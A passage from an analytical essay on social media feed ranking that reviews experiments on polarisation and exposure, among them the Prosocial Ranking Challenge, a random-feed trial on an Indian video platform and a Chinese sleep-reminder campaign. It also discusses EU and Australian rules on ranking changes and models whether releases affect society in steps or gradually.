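The Prosocial Ranking Challenge extended this method to three platforms and a much longer period. Stray and colleagues assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives between September 2024 and February 2025. Two alternatives favoured posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Another two replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes of the parties and the other with posts likely to interest both sides. The fifth added news from reliable outlets.

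The small fall in affective polarisation mentioned earlier, 0.027 standard deviations, was the combined effect of all five alternative rankings. Each showed a fall, but only two of the estimates were significant on their own: adding news (0.044) and favouring constructive posts while demoting toxic ones (0.042). The gap between how warmly people felt towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Reports of good experiences also fell by 0.038 standard deviations overall, mainly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes.

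The alternative rankings reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and Reddit by 0.2, but increased use of X by 0.32. X's own ranking may not have maximised the time people spent there, which would help explain the increase. Its formula gave a great deal of weight to replies, and people may reply to posts that make them want to leave.

### Random posts for two million people

By far the largest experiment took place in India. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a video platform similar to TikTok, which had about 200 million users and ranked posts to maximise the time people spent on it. The platform, given the pseudonym TipTop, replaced the personalised feed with randomly selected posts for two million randomly chosen users. Another six million kept the usual ranking. Kalra studied "toxic" posts, meaning political posts that a classifier scored as abusive, and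 focused on attacks on Muslims.

Over a month, users with random feeds viewed 27% fewer toxic posts, but they also spent 35% less time on the platform. About half of the fall in toxic views happened because they viewed fewer posts overall (14% fewer). The toxic share of the posts they viewed fell by only about 15%.

The averages combine opposite effects on different users. Users who had previously seen the most toxic content saw 49% less of it. Users who had seen the least went from 10 toxic posts a month to 13, because personalisation had been filtering out some of the toxic posts that a random feed shows.

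Users also partly offset the change by sharing a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. The number of toxic posts they shared fell by 20%, less than the number they viewed. Kalra concludes that existing tastes drive most of this behaviour. In a follow-up survey of more than 8,000 users, political attitudes did not differ between the groups, and the survey was large enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points.

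### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Platform and participants | Length | Change to the feed | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, 23,000; Instagram, 21,000 | 3 months | Ranked to chronological | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 4,965 | 7 weeks | Ranking switched on or off | Opinions moved right when on; none detected when off |
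| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 1,256 | 1 week | Hostile posts moved down or up | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Five less divisive rankings | Affective polarisation down 0.027 standard deviations |
| Kalra | TipTop, 8 million | 1 month | Personalised to random | None detected |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers changed. A chronological or random feed alters users' exposure to many kinds of content at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues altered only exposure to hostile posts, which they chose because earlier research had linked them to polarisation. Their result is good evidence that such posts affect people's feelings, but weaker evidence against engagement ranking, since hostile posts in their data drew no more engagement than other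 political posts. Political posts did draw more than non-political ones. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking favoured hostility, but they studied an earlier version of it.

The measured outcomes also differ. People's feelings just after reading a post change easily, and their opinions about current events change more easily than their feelings about a party they have opposed for years. Gauthier and colleagues detected a change in opinions but not in affective polarisation. The polarisation result does not contradict Stray and colleagues, because the published estimate for switching ranking on implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.03 standard deviations, which includes an effect of 0.027 in either direction.

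An experiment's length seems to matter less than one might expect. Iyer and a colleague argue that people hold stable attitudes about anything they think important, so briefly changing one source of information while the others stay the same often has no measurable effect. Yet Piccardi's one-week experiment on X produced a shift at least as large as several months of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The longer experiment could change feeds only in desktop browsers, though, and people do most of their scrolling on phones. The researchers in Piccardi's experiment told participants to use X only through the website, and selected people whose feeds contained political posts.

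The effects of platform and timing are harder to separate. X is unusually political, and the experiments on it took place after Elon Musk bought the company. Facebook's took place during an election, while emergency ranking was in force, and TipTop's took place during a calmer period in a different country. Whether people still see the accounts they follow also matters. Gauthier and colleagues point out that people in a 2018 experiment became less polarised when they stopped using Facebook altogether, which removed those accounts as well as the ranking.

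### When everyone's ranking changes

None of these experiments changed the supply of posts. Even Kalra's two million users were only 1% of the platform, too few to affect what creators earned from a toxic video. A platform-wide release gives everyone who posts a reason to adapt. Comparing individual users doesn't capture this adaptation, as was also the case with Facebook's 2018 holdout.

Suppose a platform demotes hostile posts. With the old supply, the average person's hostile posts fall from 10 a day to 8. Posters then notice that hostility no longer pays and write a quarter less of it:

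| Hostile posts seen per day | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Old supply | 10 | 8 |
| New supply | 7.5 | 6 |

In this invented case, the release takes people from 10 to 6, a fall of 4. An experiment before the release compares 10 with 8 and measures a fall of 2. A holdout after the release compares 7.5 with 6 and measures a fall of 1.5. Both designs understate the effect, and the holdout understates it more, because the people kept on the old ranking benefit from the new supply.

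Stray and colleagues expect experiments on individual users to understate how much their rankings would reduce polarisation. If a whole platform adopted the rankings, they think, journalists and politicians would have a reason to be more constructive, and less polarised users would share less polarising material with their friends. The same reasoning applies to a ranking change that rewards provocation. If publishers and parties did become harsher after 2018, as some told Facebook they had, experiments on individual users would understate the harm.

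But the supply response can also reduce a release's benefit. Posters who learn that a classifier demotes insults may express the same hostility in ways it doesn't recognise. If they recovered half of the lost exposure, people in the example would see 9 hostile posts a day instead of 8, and the experiment would have overstated the benefit. A chronological feed given to one person only reorders existing posts, but if everyone had one, anybody who wanted attention would post as often as possible. The platform-wide effect could then have the opposite sign to the effect measured in the experiment.

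Users can also move to other apps. In Kalra's experiment, those who had seen the most toxic content cut back most on TipTop and reported spending more time on other apps. Their exposure would fall in TipTop's logs even if they found the same material elsewhere. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, the friends and creators these users talked to might leave with them, and the harm might move to another platform.

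Another bias arises because people whose ranking is switched off still follow accounts that ranking may have led them to. The experiment therefore measures only what ranking adds from then on, which may be much less than everything it has changed since they joined.

A recent change at X shows how hard it is to interpret a platform-wide result. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes an August 2026 post by Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, responding to the study by Epstein and colleagues. Bier wrote that X had known angry replies were bringing people more posts of the same kind. He said that in July X had multiplied the effect of predicted replies by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that this had reduced "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. That figure includes changes in what people post only if it comes from comparing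 the whole site before and after the release, and such a comparison would also include the effects of everything else that was different on X that month.

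## Are ranking changes really released in discrete steps?

Some ranking changes take effect on a specific date, but that date usually falls partway through a longer process. Companies test a new formula before they announce it and revise it afterwards. Their models also keep learning from what users do, so a feed can come to favour different content even while the formula stays the same.

### Why a release can look like a step

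A company can change a team's goal in a single meeting. Facebook's News Feed team adopted meaningful interactions as its goal in November 2017, before it had a formula for that goal. A team uses its goal to decide which experiments to launch, so the change affected every later launch. In a January 2018 interview that Metz quotes, Mosseri called the change a "rebalancing" and said Facebook had been "slightly overvaluing" time spent. Even a slight change in how a team values time spent can add up if the team applies it to every launch.

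Platforms can also bring a new formula to very many people within weeks. Metz estimated that Facebook's algorithms affected more than a third of the world's people. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told her that the switch to MSI was "rewiring the whole network" and called for thousands of different tests. YouTube's switch to watch time is the clearest case of a step, because daily views fell by about a fifth in one day.

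### Tests before the date, revisions after it

Facebook tested MSI on subsets of users three times before launch, at various strengths. Some people had therefore already used a version of the new feed when the company announced it. Facebook also chose the launch strength from a range, so there was never just one "new formula" to compare with the old one.

Facebook began revising the formula within months, and these later changes had dates too. A staff post of 15 September 2020 gave around 1 October as the date for one group of revisions. To outsiders, a series of small unannounced steps looks much like gradual change. Such steps can add up to a large change, as the successive cuts to the weight on emoji reactions did.

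The same release can also change feeds more in some places than in others. Zuckerman pointed out that people in Myanmar used Facebook more as a news service than as a personal network. A formula that favoured posts from friends would probably have changed their feeds more than the feeds of people who used Facebook mainly to keep up with friends.

Staged rollouts and later revisions make the MSI change harder to date, but they don't show how large it was. They therefore don't support the claim by Facebook's spokeswoman that MSI was not a "sea change".

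### A one-week campaign with effects that lasted two months

Recommender systems learn from behaviour that their own recommendations helped to produce. If a system rarely shows someone football videos, it gets little evidence about whether that person likes football and may never correct its low estimate of their interest. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, call this an "inaction zone". They studied a campaign that seems to have accidentally pushed a recommender out of one.

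The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, most of them under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform ranks videos by a weighted score, as X and Instagram do. For a random 10% of users, it added a constant to the score of the sleep reminders between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m.:

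score = usual score + b

Once a reminder had appeared in a user's feed, the platform removed the boost for that user. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from this group with 100,000 from the control group.

The treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. that week, and 2.18% more time overall, although the reminders were supposed to reduce late-night use. The average user gets about 400 videos a day, so one boosted clip would be at most 0.25% of a day's recommendations and about 0.03% of those over the eight-day campaign.

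About 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole difference in use, their effect on the people who saw one because of the boost must have been much larger than the group average. Luo and colleagues estimate it at 93% more night-time use, relative to an average that includes the third of users who never opened the app at night. Excluding them from the baseline lowers the increase to about 60%, which is still large for a single short clip.

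The boost ended after a week, but total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for another six weeks before the difference faded. Night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Time spent on live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, was the same in both groups throughout.

Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to the recommender's own adaptation. The platform infers a numerical profile of each user's tastes from past behaviour. Before the campaign, it underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and seldom recommended them. The boost put such a video into a user's feed, the user responded to it, and the platform used that response to update the profile. After the boost ended, related videos scored higher than they had before the campaign, so the system kept recommending more of them.

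The make-up of people's feeds fits this account:

| Category | Share of control group's feed | Relative change in campaign week | Relative change over next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.85% | +3.89% |
| Anime | 3.19% | +2.19% | +2.45% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.46% | +0.58% |
| Civic news | 4.85% | −1.14% | −0.94% |
| Current affairs and news | 0.61% | −1.83% | −1.29% |
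| Reading and books | 1.26% | −2.42% | −2.41% |

These shifts are small, with games going from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%, but the categories that gained most were generally those that fans of celebrity videos had already been getting before the experiment. The campaign also slightly reduced the share of news in people's feeds, although the platform had not changed how it ranked news.

There are other possible explanations. People may watch different things late at night, so staying up later could have changed the mix by itself. But the extra night-time use fell by at least half after the campaign, while the gain for games stayed the same. The reminders might also have worked as advertisements for celebrities. To test this, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two parts:

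videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that people play

An advertisement would mainly affect the second part, by making people keener to watch. A change in the recommender would show up in the first part, and it did. The second part also rose in almost every category, perhaps because the recommendations suited people better or because people had got into the habit of watching more.

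The experiment is strong evidence that the campaign increased use, because the platform assigned users at random. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker, because Luo and colleagues inferred it from the feeds without observing the model update, and the platform never told them the size of b. If they are right, a temporary change can have a clear start date but no clear end date. Tests of a new formula before its launch could leave similar traces in participants' profiles.

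### What X's published code can and can't date

X has published its ranking code several times since 2023, so it is the best place to look for changes in weights. The 2023 weights strongly favoured conversation. A reply added 13.5 points to a post's score, a reply that the post's author then engaged with added 75, and a predicted report to moderators subtracted 369.

Each publication shows the weights at a single point in time, so X could have cut the reply weight between 2023 and August 2026 all at once or in several stages. It is also unclear whether replies count for less overall. If the 15-fold multiplier that Bier described for friends' posts applies to the published weight, a reply to a friend's post is now worth 75 points, far more than in 2023, while a reply to a stranger's is worth 5.

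In January 2026 X moved the predictions to a large model built on the same design as Grok, the language model made by its sister company xAI. X said it had removed every hand-engineered feature, meaning the signals that engineers had chosen and coded. The new model predicts what each user is likely to do next from their history of engagement. X kept the weighted sum, so the objective did not change, but the new model could have altered people's feeds more than most changes to the weights do.

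Outsiders have also tried to date a change from its effects. Australian researchers Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic reported in 2024 that engagement with a set of prominent X accounts had jumped in mid-July that year. Elon Musk's posts gained the most, and their views more than doubled. Republican-leaning accounts also gained views relative to Democratic-leaning ones, but not likes or reposts. Graham and Andrejevic suggested that X might have changed its algorithm.

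The timing of the break is the main reason to doubt that a ranking change caused it. The break came at about 13 July, when Donald Trump survived an assassination attempt and Musk endorsed him. Interest in Musk and in Republican politicians would have surged that week under any ranking formula. Republican accounts did not see a relative rise in likes and reposts to match the rise in views, which is some evidence for a ranking change, since enthusiastic new readers would probably have liked and reposted too. But the study covered few accounts, curious people can view a post without liking it, and X did not announce a ranking change for that date.

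### What counts as a change of objective when software sets the weights?

When engineers choose the weights, a change of objective is easy to define, even if it may be hard to observe, but many engineers no longer choose them. Instagram uses an automated search to tune its weights, and YouTube's 2024 system learns how to combine its predictions and retrains continuously. The weights in such systems may shift every day without anyone deciding, for example, that a comment should count for more.

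People still choose what the search or the training tries to raise, such as visits to the app or satisfaction with a video, and it makes sense to treat that choice as the objective. Replacing minutes watched with satisfaction as the reward is then a change of objective, while the daily movement of the weights under either reward is not. Such a change still has a date, but the date is less informative about the feed, because the weights may take weeks to settle afterwards and will move again whenever users' behaviour changes.

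A company that still has a weighted sum can measure how much of a change comes from each source. It would score the same posts for the same users with the old system and the new one. For a single action, with old weight w and prediction p, and new values w′ and p′,

w′p′ − wp = (w′ − w)p + w′(p′ − p)

The first term on the right is the effect of the new weight, and the second is the effect of the new prediction. If the weight on replies falls from 13.5 to 5 while the predicted chance of a reply rises from 1% to 2%, the new weight lowers the score by 0.085 and the new prediction raises it by 0.05. The score falls by only 0.035 because the higher prediction offsets more than half of the effect of the lower weight.

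Outsiders can't do this calculation without the predictions, which X's published weights don't include. If a system has no separate weights, even the company's engineers can't separate the two terms. They could still measure how much the order of posts had changed since last month, which may matter more to readers.

### Rules triggered by a release

The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, deals with both sudden and gradual change. Its strictest rules require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to elections and civic debate, at least once a year. These platforms must also do so before deploying any functionality likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

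The second duty suits a release like MSI, which Facebook would presumably have had to assess in advance. But the Act sets no threshold for how large a change in a weight must be for its impact to be "critical", and the platform makes the first judgement. A company that regards its new formula as a rebalancing might well decide that it needs no special assessment. Gradual drift falls under the yearly assessment, so a platform could take up to a year to examine it. The duties remain in force, and regulators have begun to apply them to changes of model. In January 2026 the European Commission extended an investigation of X to cover its switch to a Grok-based recommender.

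Australia has gone further in one respect, by legislating for what people see when they open an app. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), platforms must notify new and existing users and let them choose a default feed, either with personalised recommendations or with the friends and creators they follow. Press reports have described a larger change, a switch to chronological feeds. Hutchinson (2026), for example, wrote of a plan to make algorithms opt-in in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* Rintoul, in *Social media laws*, reported that the draft fell short of what the Greens and safety advocates wanted, which was a feed without algorithmic recommendations unless the user turned them on.

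Parliament passed the legislation on 25 November 2026, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The law does not yet require any app to change its feed. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) explains that the wider duty of care has a 12-month transition, and that the government is still consulting on which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work. The maximum penalty for breaching the duty is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The opposition has promised to repeal the law if it wins the 2028 election.

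Choosing a feed of only the accounts one follows doesn't guarantee chronological order. Rintoul described that option as chronological, but GeekRadar points out that it determines only which accounts supply the posts, not how the platform orders them. A platform might therefore be able to rank friends' posts by predicted comments, much as Facebook did in 2018.

Whether the Australian rule produces a step depends on how many people change their default, and when. If every user gets the notice in the same week and 30% choose a feed of the accounts they follow, the average feed will shift abruptly by 30% of the difference between the two options. If platforms send the notices over several months, the same shift will happen gradually. The proportion could also change later, since the communications minister, Anika Wells, has said that people will be able to make the choice "over and over". Hutchinson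 notes that Meta and others report less engagement with chronological feeds, which gives platforms a reason to prefer that few people switch, so the rules on how the controls work may matter as much as the right to choose.

The Australian duty of care is less suited to catching a change of objective. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), the draft published in September, defines a service as having a "recommender feature" if it can select material using any information associated with a user's account and display it to that user. A feed ranked by watch time and one ranked by comments both meet this definition, so replacing one objective with the other would not change whether a service had the feature. Read literally, the definition also covers a plain list of posts from followed accounts, because the list of accounts is information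 about the user.

The draft did require providers to assess risks and, according to the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers, to do so in writing. But the harms it listed were mostly things like child abuse material, threats of violence, terrorism and the promotion of self-harm, with a further list for children. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) saw little to suggest that the duty would in practice cover democracy, electoral integrity or media freedom, which are central to the European law. On that reading, a ranking formula that made political argument more hostile without spreading any of the listed material could fall outside the Australian duty, even if a platform introduced it suddenly.

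## Do discrete releases put pressure on society in steps?

A release can take only days or weeks to change what a platform rewards, but most of the people and organisations that respond to those rewards change more slowly, so a sudden release can have a gradual social effect. A gradual change can also have a sudden effect when people imitate one another or respond only after it passes a threshold.

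### The argument for steps

The argument has three premises:

- Companies change their ranking objectives on particular dates.
- A new objective changes at once what the ranking rewards.
- Users, producers and voters respond to what the ranking rewards.

If all three are true, proxy pressure rises in steps. Society changes in steps only if people also respond quickly, and that premise is the weakest part of the argument.

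The claim about dates is accurate enough for ranking weights. Facebook rolled out its 2018 formula to users over several weeks, so the average weights changed gradually, but newsrooms take much longer than that to change their habits.

Rewards also change almost at once, at least in users' feeds. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* gives figures for people whose Facebook feeds became chronological in 2020. Political content rose from 13.5% of the feed to about 15.6%, and content from untrustworthy sources from 2.6% to about 4.4%, while uncivil content fell from 3.2% to about 1.8%. These are three-month averages, so they don't show how quickly the feeds changed, but a feed sorted by date is in a different order the next time a person opens it. Producers' rewards take longer to settle, because reach also depends on how readers react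 and on what the models learn from those reactions.

There is good evidence that producers respond to rewards, and weaker evidence that voters do. Publishers and parties said they had adapted to the 2018 formula, and experiments show that people learn from likes what to post. The Italian and American surveys suggest that attitudes moved after the release, but they can't rule out other causes.

### How a step turns into a ramp

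Suppose a release changes the level at which something will eventually settle, such as the share of angry posts. If each day closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, the share of the full effect reached after time t is

share = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

Here τ (tau) is a response time. After one response time, 63% of the full effect has arrived, and after three, 95%. The table uses illustrative values of one week for exposure, six months for producers and three years for attitudes:

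| Time since release | Exposure (τ = 1 week) | Producers (τ = 6 months) | Attitudes (τ = 3 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 99% | 15% | 3% |
| 6 months | 100% | 63% | 15% |
| 1 year | 100% | 86% | 28% |
| 3 years | 100% | nearly 100% | 63% |

On these figures, a study that ended after a month would capture nearly all of the effect on exposure but almost none of the effect on attitudes. Attitudes would start to climb at the release and level off only years later, so a graph of the first year alone would show a kink rather than a jump.

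The table assumes that attitudes respond directly to the new formula. If they respond instead to what producers post, the delays add up. Attitudes would then have moved 0.2% of the way to their new level after 30 days and about 17% after a year, with no visible bend at the release date.

The effects of repeated releases blend together in the same way. If a company makes one change of equal size every year for many years, exposure rises in yearly steps, but attitudes rise in nearly a straight line, at a rate that varies only between 0.84 and 1.18 times its average. From attitude surveys alone, it would be very hard to tell this company from one that changed its formula slightly every day.

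### Are attitudes really that slow?

Some feelings clearly change within days, so a response time of three years can't be right for every attitude. In the one-week experiment on X, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party. If the response time were three years, one week would produce only 0.6% of the full effect, and the full effect would have to exceed 300 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

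The Italian survey points the same way. If attitudes had a response time of three years, on average about 8% of the full effect would have appeared over the first half of 2018. Germano and colleagues estimated that non-moderate ideology rose by 4.6 points in that period, which would imply an eventual rise of about 58 points. Since 36% of people were already non-moderate, almost everyone who followed politics online would eventually become so. A three-year response time would also have more than doubled the estimate for April to December 2018, but it was only slightly higher, at 5.0 points. Either attitudes respond within months or something else, such as the election, caused much of the rise. The margins of error are too wide to determine the speed from these two estimates alone.

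Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users adjust to ranking changes over about three months, and conclude that their six-month experiment probably measured the full effect. If three months means 95% of the adjustment, the response time is about one month. But that experience is about how people use a service, and their feelings about political parties may change more slowly. If the response time were three years, the 1.5-degree narrowing measured at six months would be about 15% of the full effect, which would be about 10 degrees.

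Discrete releases probably put pressure on society both in steps and gradually. A person's mood and feelings about political opponents may shift within days and shift back as quickly, while party loyalty, friendships and voting habits may take years to change. A release could therefore cause a small early step followed by a long, gradual change.

### Adding up posts and platforms

Two posts swap places in the ranking as soon as the comment weight crosses a threshold, which differs from pair to pair. In the earlier example of a pleasant post and a talked-about one, the threshold was 4 points per comment. Suppose the thresholds lie between 1 and 100 points, with equal numbers of pairs in each doubling of the weight. Raising the weight from 1 to 30 would then reverse 74% of the pairs, while raising it by 10%, for example from 30 to 33, would reverse about 2%. A company could go from 1 to 30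 in one release or in about 36 releases that each raise the weight by 10%, and the feed would end up the same.

In Luo and colleagues' sleep-reminder campaign, one change crossed the threshold for some people and not others. The platform boosted the reminders equally for everyone in the treatment group, but the study's figures imply that only about 27% of those who opened the app during the boosted hours received one. Some of the others may have scrolled less, but the boost was evidently too small for some feeds.

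Across many posts, a small change in a weight has a small total effect, as in the popularity model, where exposure depends smoothly on the weight η. But a large change made all at once still has a sudden effect. If a company raises a weight from 1 to 30 overnight, most of the affected pairs of posts change places overnight too.

Total exposure across platforms does change more gradually than exposure on any one platform. For someone who divides their time equally between three services, a change on one of them has a third of the effect on their total exposure. If ten equally popular platforms each made one change over five years, at unrelated dates, total exposure would rise in ten small steps, on average about six months apart. Some changes would also partly cancel out. For example, YouTube began to favour viewing time in 2012, while Facebook moved away from it in 2018.

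Copying would undo this smoothing. If the other nine platforms adopted the first one's formula within three months, society would experience something close to a single step. Companies do publish some of their methods, as YouTube did in 2016, but that shows only that others could have copied them.

### Pressure that rises between releases

Proxy pressure can also grow while the formula stays the same, because the predictions improve. Suppose a feed has room for the top 1% of posts, ranked by predicted comments. A producer can make an average post more provocative, so that the number of comments it would attract rises by one standard deviation. The benefit depends on how well predictions correlate with actual comments. If both follow bell curves, the post's chances of getting into the feed are:

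| Correlation of predictions with actual comments | Average post | More provocative post | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.74% | 1.68% | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.18% | 1.55% | 8.5 |

When predictions are poor, many average posts get into the feed by luck. When predictions are better, being provocative makes a post more than eight times as likely to get in, even though a comment still earns the same number of points. Better predictions would also strengthen the reward for useful posts if the formula measured usefulness well.

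This kind of growth would probably be gradual. Fraxanet and colleagues found that likes, comments and shares rose steadily relative to views and clicks from 2017 to 2020, through both of Facebook's major ranking changes. Improvements in prediction could produce that pattern, as could a change in users' habits.

Studies of individual releases are badly suited to finding gradual effects. An interrupted time series analysis treats steady growth as part of the earlier trend and attributes only departures from that trend to the release. If better predictions made a feed slightly more divisive every month for ten years, this method might find no effect at any release date, even if the total change was large.

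### What can make a break sharp

Luo and colleagues model a recommender that is costly to update, so it changes its policy only when the evidence about users' tastes is strong. The policy stays the same in an "inaction zone" of weaker evidence, which they compare to shops keeping their prices fixed because changing them costs money. The feed could therefore change suddenly in response to a gradual shift in tastes, even on a date with no release.

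Newsrooms also face costs when they reorganise. Hiring a video team or dropping a section makes sense only if the expected gain in readers is large, so a small change in ranking might have no effect and a slightly larger one might cause a reorganisation. The size of change needed probably differs between newsrooms, in which case the industry will change more gradually than any one newsroom. If it were the same for all of them, they would all reorganise together.

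Imitation can delay a response and then speed it up. In a standard model of how new products spread, a few people adopt a product independently and others copy them. Suppose that each month 1% of the remaining producers discover a new style of post independently, and that copying raises this monthly rate by up to 50 percentage points as the style spreads. The share using it would be 7% after three months, 28% after six, 66% after nine and 90% after a year. Growth would be fastest around the eighth month, whereas in the earlier response model change is always fastest at the start.

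The local Republican parties' rise in engagement was similarly delayed. According to Kissell's interview with the researchers, the two parties had drawn similar numbers of interactions for years before a sudden change in autumn 2018. Imitation among local parties and their supporters could explain why the change came months after Facebook's January release. But a different rate of copying could explain a change in any other month, so the timing is weak evidence. Reuning and colleagues conclude only that "it seems possible" that ranking changes were responsible.

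### What happens when a weight goes back down?

In the simple response model, reversing a release undoes its effects as quickly as they developed. With a response time of six months, producers would undo 86% of their changes within a year, although imitation can prevent this.

Suppose that a party loses 1 unit of goodwill by attacking opponents but gains r units from the ranking. It gains another 0.6 if its rivals are attacking too, because staying polite would then make it look weak. If no party is attacking, none will start until r exceeds 1, but once all of them are attacking, none will stop until r falls below 0.4. So if no party was attacking and a platform raised r from 0.5 to 1.1, they would all start, and they would continue after the platform restored r to 0.5.

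Luo and colleagues' experiment provides direct evidence that the effect persisted. The extra night-time use was 13.8% in the campaign week and 3.6% in the eighth week after it. A response time of about six weeks would fit both figures, but it would also predict 11.7% in the first week after the campaign, and extra use never exceeded about 6.9% after the campaign. Part of the effect apparently disappeared when the boost ended, and the rest faded much more slowly.

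The effects of a ranking change can also persist through people's connections. In the X experiment that switched ranking on and off, users kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed. Shaw found that homophily on Facebook remained high for the rest of the period covered by the data, and inferred that users had not changed their friendships to offset the new ranking.

Other changes have reversed quickly. After Facebook stopped giving points for angry reactions, users got less misinformation. Reactions to news posts nearly doubled around the time that Facebook stopped demoting political content in January 2025. Both changes were in what people saw or clicked on. Lasting effects are more plausible in things that people build up over time, such as the accounts they follow, the staff a publisher hires or a party's style of campaigning.

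Facebook reduced the weight on reshares in early 2020. This undid part of the 2018 change, so it should have been a good test. Engagement with news links fell, but the gap between what conservatives and liberals clicked on widened again. That could mean habits from 2018 had persisted, comments had gained influence, or Covid-19 had overwhelmed any effect of ranking.

### The shapes in the data

The table sorts the documented releases by what researchers or companies measured and the shape they observed:

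| Release | Measure | Observed shape | Can the data tell the shapes apart? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube watch time, March 2012 | Exposure: daily views | Step: fell by about 20% in a day | Partly: no published series shows how long the fall lasted | Goodrow |
| YouTube watch time, March 2012 | Exposure: viewing time | Step and kink: rose at once, then kept rising | No: the company gave no figures | YouTube |
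| "Friends and family", June 2016 | Producers: political share of posts | None for two years, then a rise | No: yearly windows that overlap the 2018 release | Zaman and colleagues |
| MSI, January 2018 | Exposure: homophily | Step: rose sharply and stayed higher | Partly: monthly data could hide a short climb | Shaw |
| MSI, January 2018 | Users: engagement with news links | Kink: a fall became a rise | No: the method finds only changes of slope | Fraxanet and colleagues |
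| MSI, January 2018 | Users: political range of sites that liberals and centrists clicked on | Step: narrowed suddenly, then stayed level | Partly: monthly data | Fraxanet and colleagues |
| MSI, January 2018 | Users: lead of less reliable outlets | Ramp: grew over several months | No: three-month averages | Shaw |
| MSI, January 2018 | Users: engagement with local Republican parties | Step: rose in autumn 2018 | Partly: the delay leaves the cause uncertain | Reuning and colleagues |
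| MSI, January 2018 | Producers: political share of posts | Rise of unknown shape | No: yearly windows | Zaman and colleagues |
| MSI, January 2018 | Producers: number of political posts | None: changed by under 1% | Partly: yearly windows could hide a brief change | Zaman and colleagues |
| MSI, January 2018 | Attitudes: ideology in Italy | Ramp: significant from the third month | No: wide margins and an election | Germano and colleagues |
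| MSI, January 2018 | Attitudes: ideology in the United States | Rise of unknown shape | No: six irregular surveys | Germano and colleagues |
| Lower weight on reshares, early 2020 | Users: engagement with news links | Kink: a rise became a fall | No: uncertain date, and Covid-19 | Fraxanet and colleagues |
| Less political content, 2021–2023 | Users: reactions to news posts | Ramp: fell over two years, with two sharper drops | Partly: Facebook made the change in stages | *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm* |
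| Less political content, 2021–2023 | Producers: political share of posts | None | No: yearly windows | Zaman and colleagues |
| Demotion ended, January 2025 | Users: reactions to news posts | Step: nearly doubled | Partly: the series ends within weeks | *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm* |

The clearest steps are in exposure and engagement. Neither attitude series shows a step, but a step would not have been clearly visible in either. In Italy, the effect became statistically significant in the third month but may have begun earlier, because an effect that was constant from January could have missed significance in some months by chance.

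Researchers sometimes describe the timing of a change more precisely than their data allow. Zaman and colleagues call the 2018 rise in the political share of posts "immediate", although their shortest window is a year. In an earlier draft, Shaw wrote both that the lead of less reliable outlets "jumped" at the release and that it grew through a gradual "uptake effect". A three-month average can't distinguish a jump from gradual growth.

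Monthly totals are better, but still coarse. If Facebook's new formula had taken full effect on 11 January 2018, January's total would show 68% of the effect and February's all of it. If the effect had grown steadily until the end of February, the two months would show about 15% and 71%. Only these two figures would distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one, and both also include ordinary monthly variation. Shaw's homophily estimates are a little less precise still, because they compare one month's shares with the next month's views, so the estimate for December 2017 already includes views from January.

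Daily counts of exposure would show whether it changed suddenly or gradually, provided the company also published the share of users on each version of the formula each day. To study producers, researchers would need weekly counts from a fixed list of pages, with separate figures for pages that started or closed. Zaman and colleagues may already have much of what they need, since their model estimates an effect for each date before adding the effects together. A graph of those estimates would show whether the political share jumped in January 2018 or climbed during the year.

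Detecting a step in attitudes would require much larger surveys. To distinguish a sudden change of 0.05 standard deviations from a gradual one that is only half complete, researchers would need to detect a difference of 0.025 standard deviations, which takes about 25,000 people in each of two groups at every survey date. Re-interviewing the same people would reduce that number, as would frequent short questions like the one Stray and colleagues placed in participants' feeds each week. If a company also introduced a formula in different countries at different, randomly chosen times, researchers could align the results by time since release, and a national election would no longer fall at the same point in every series.
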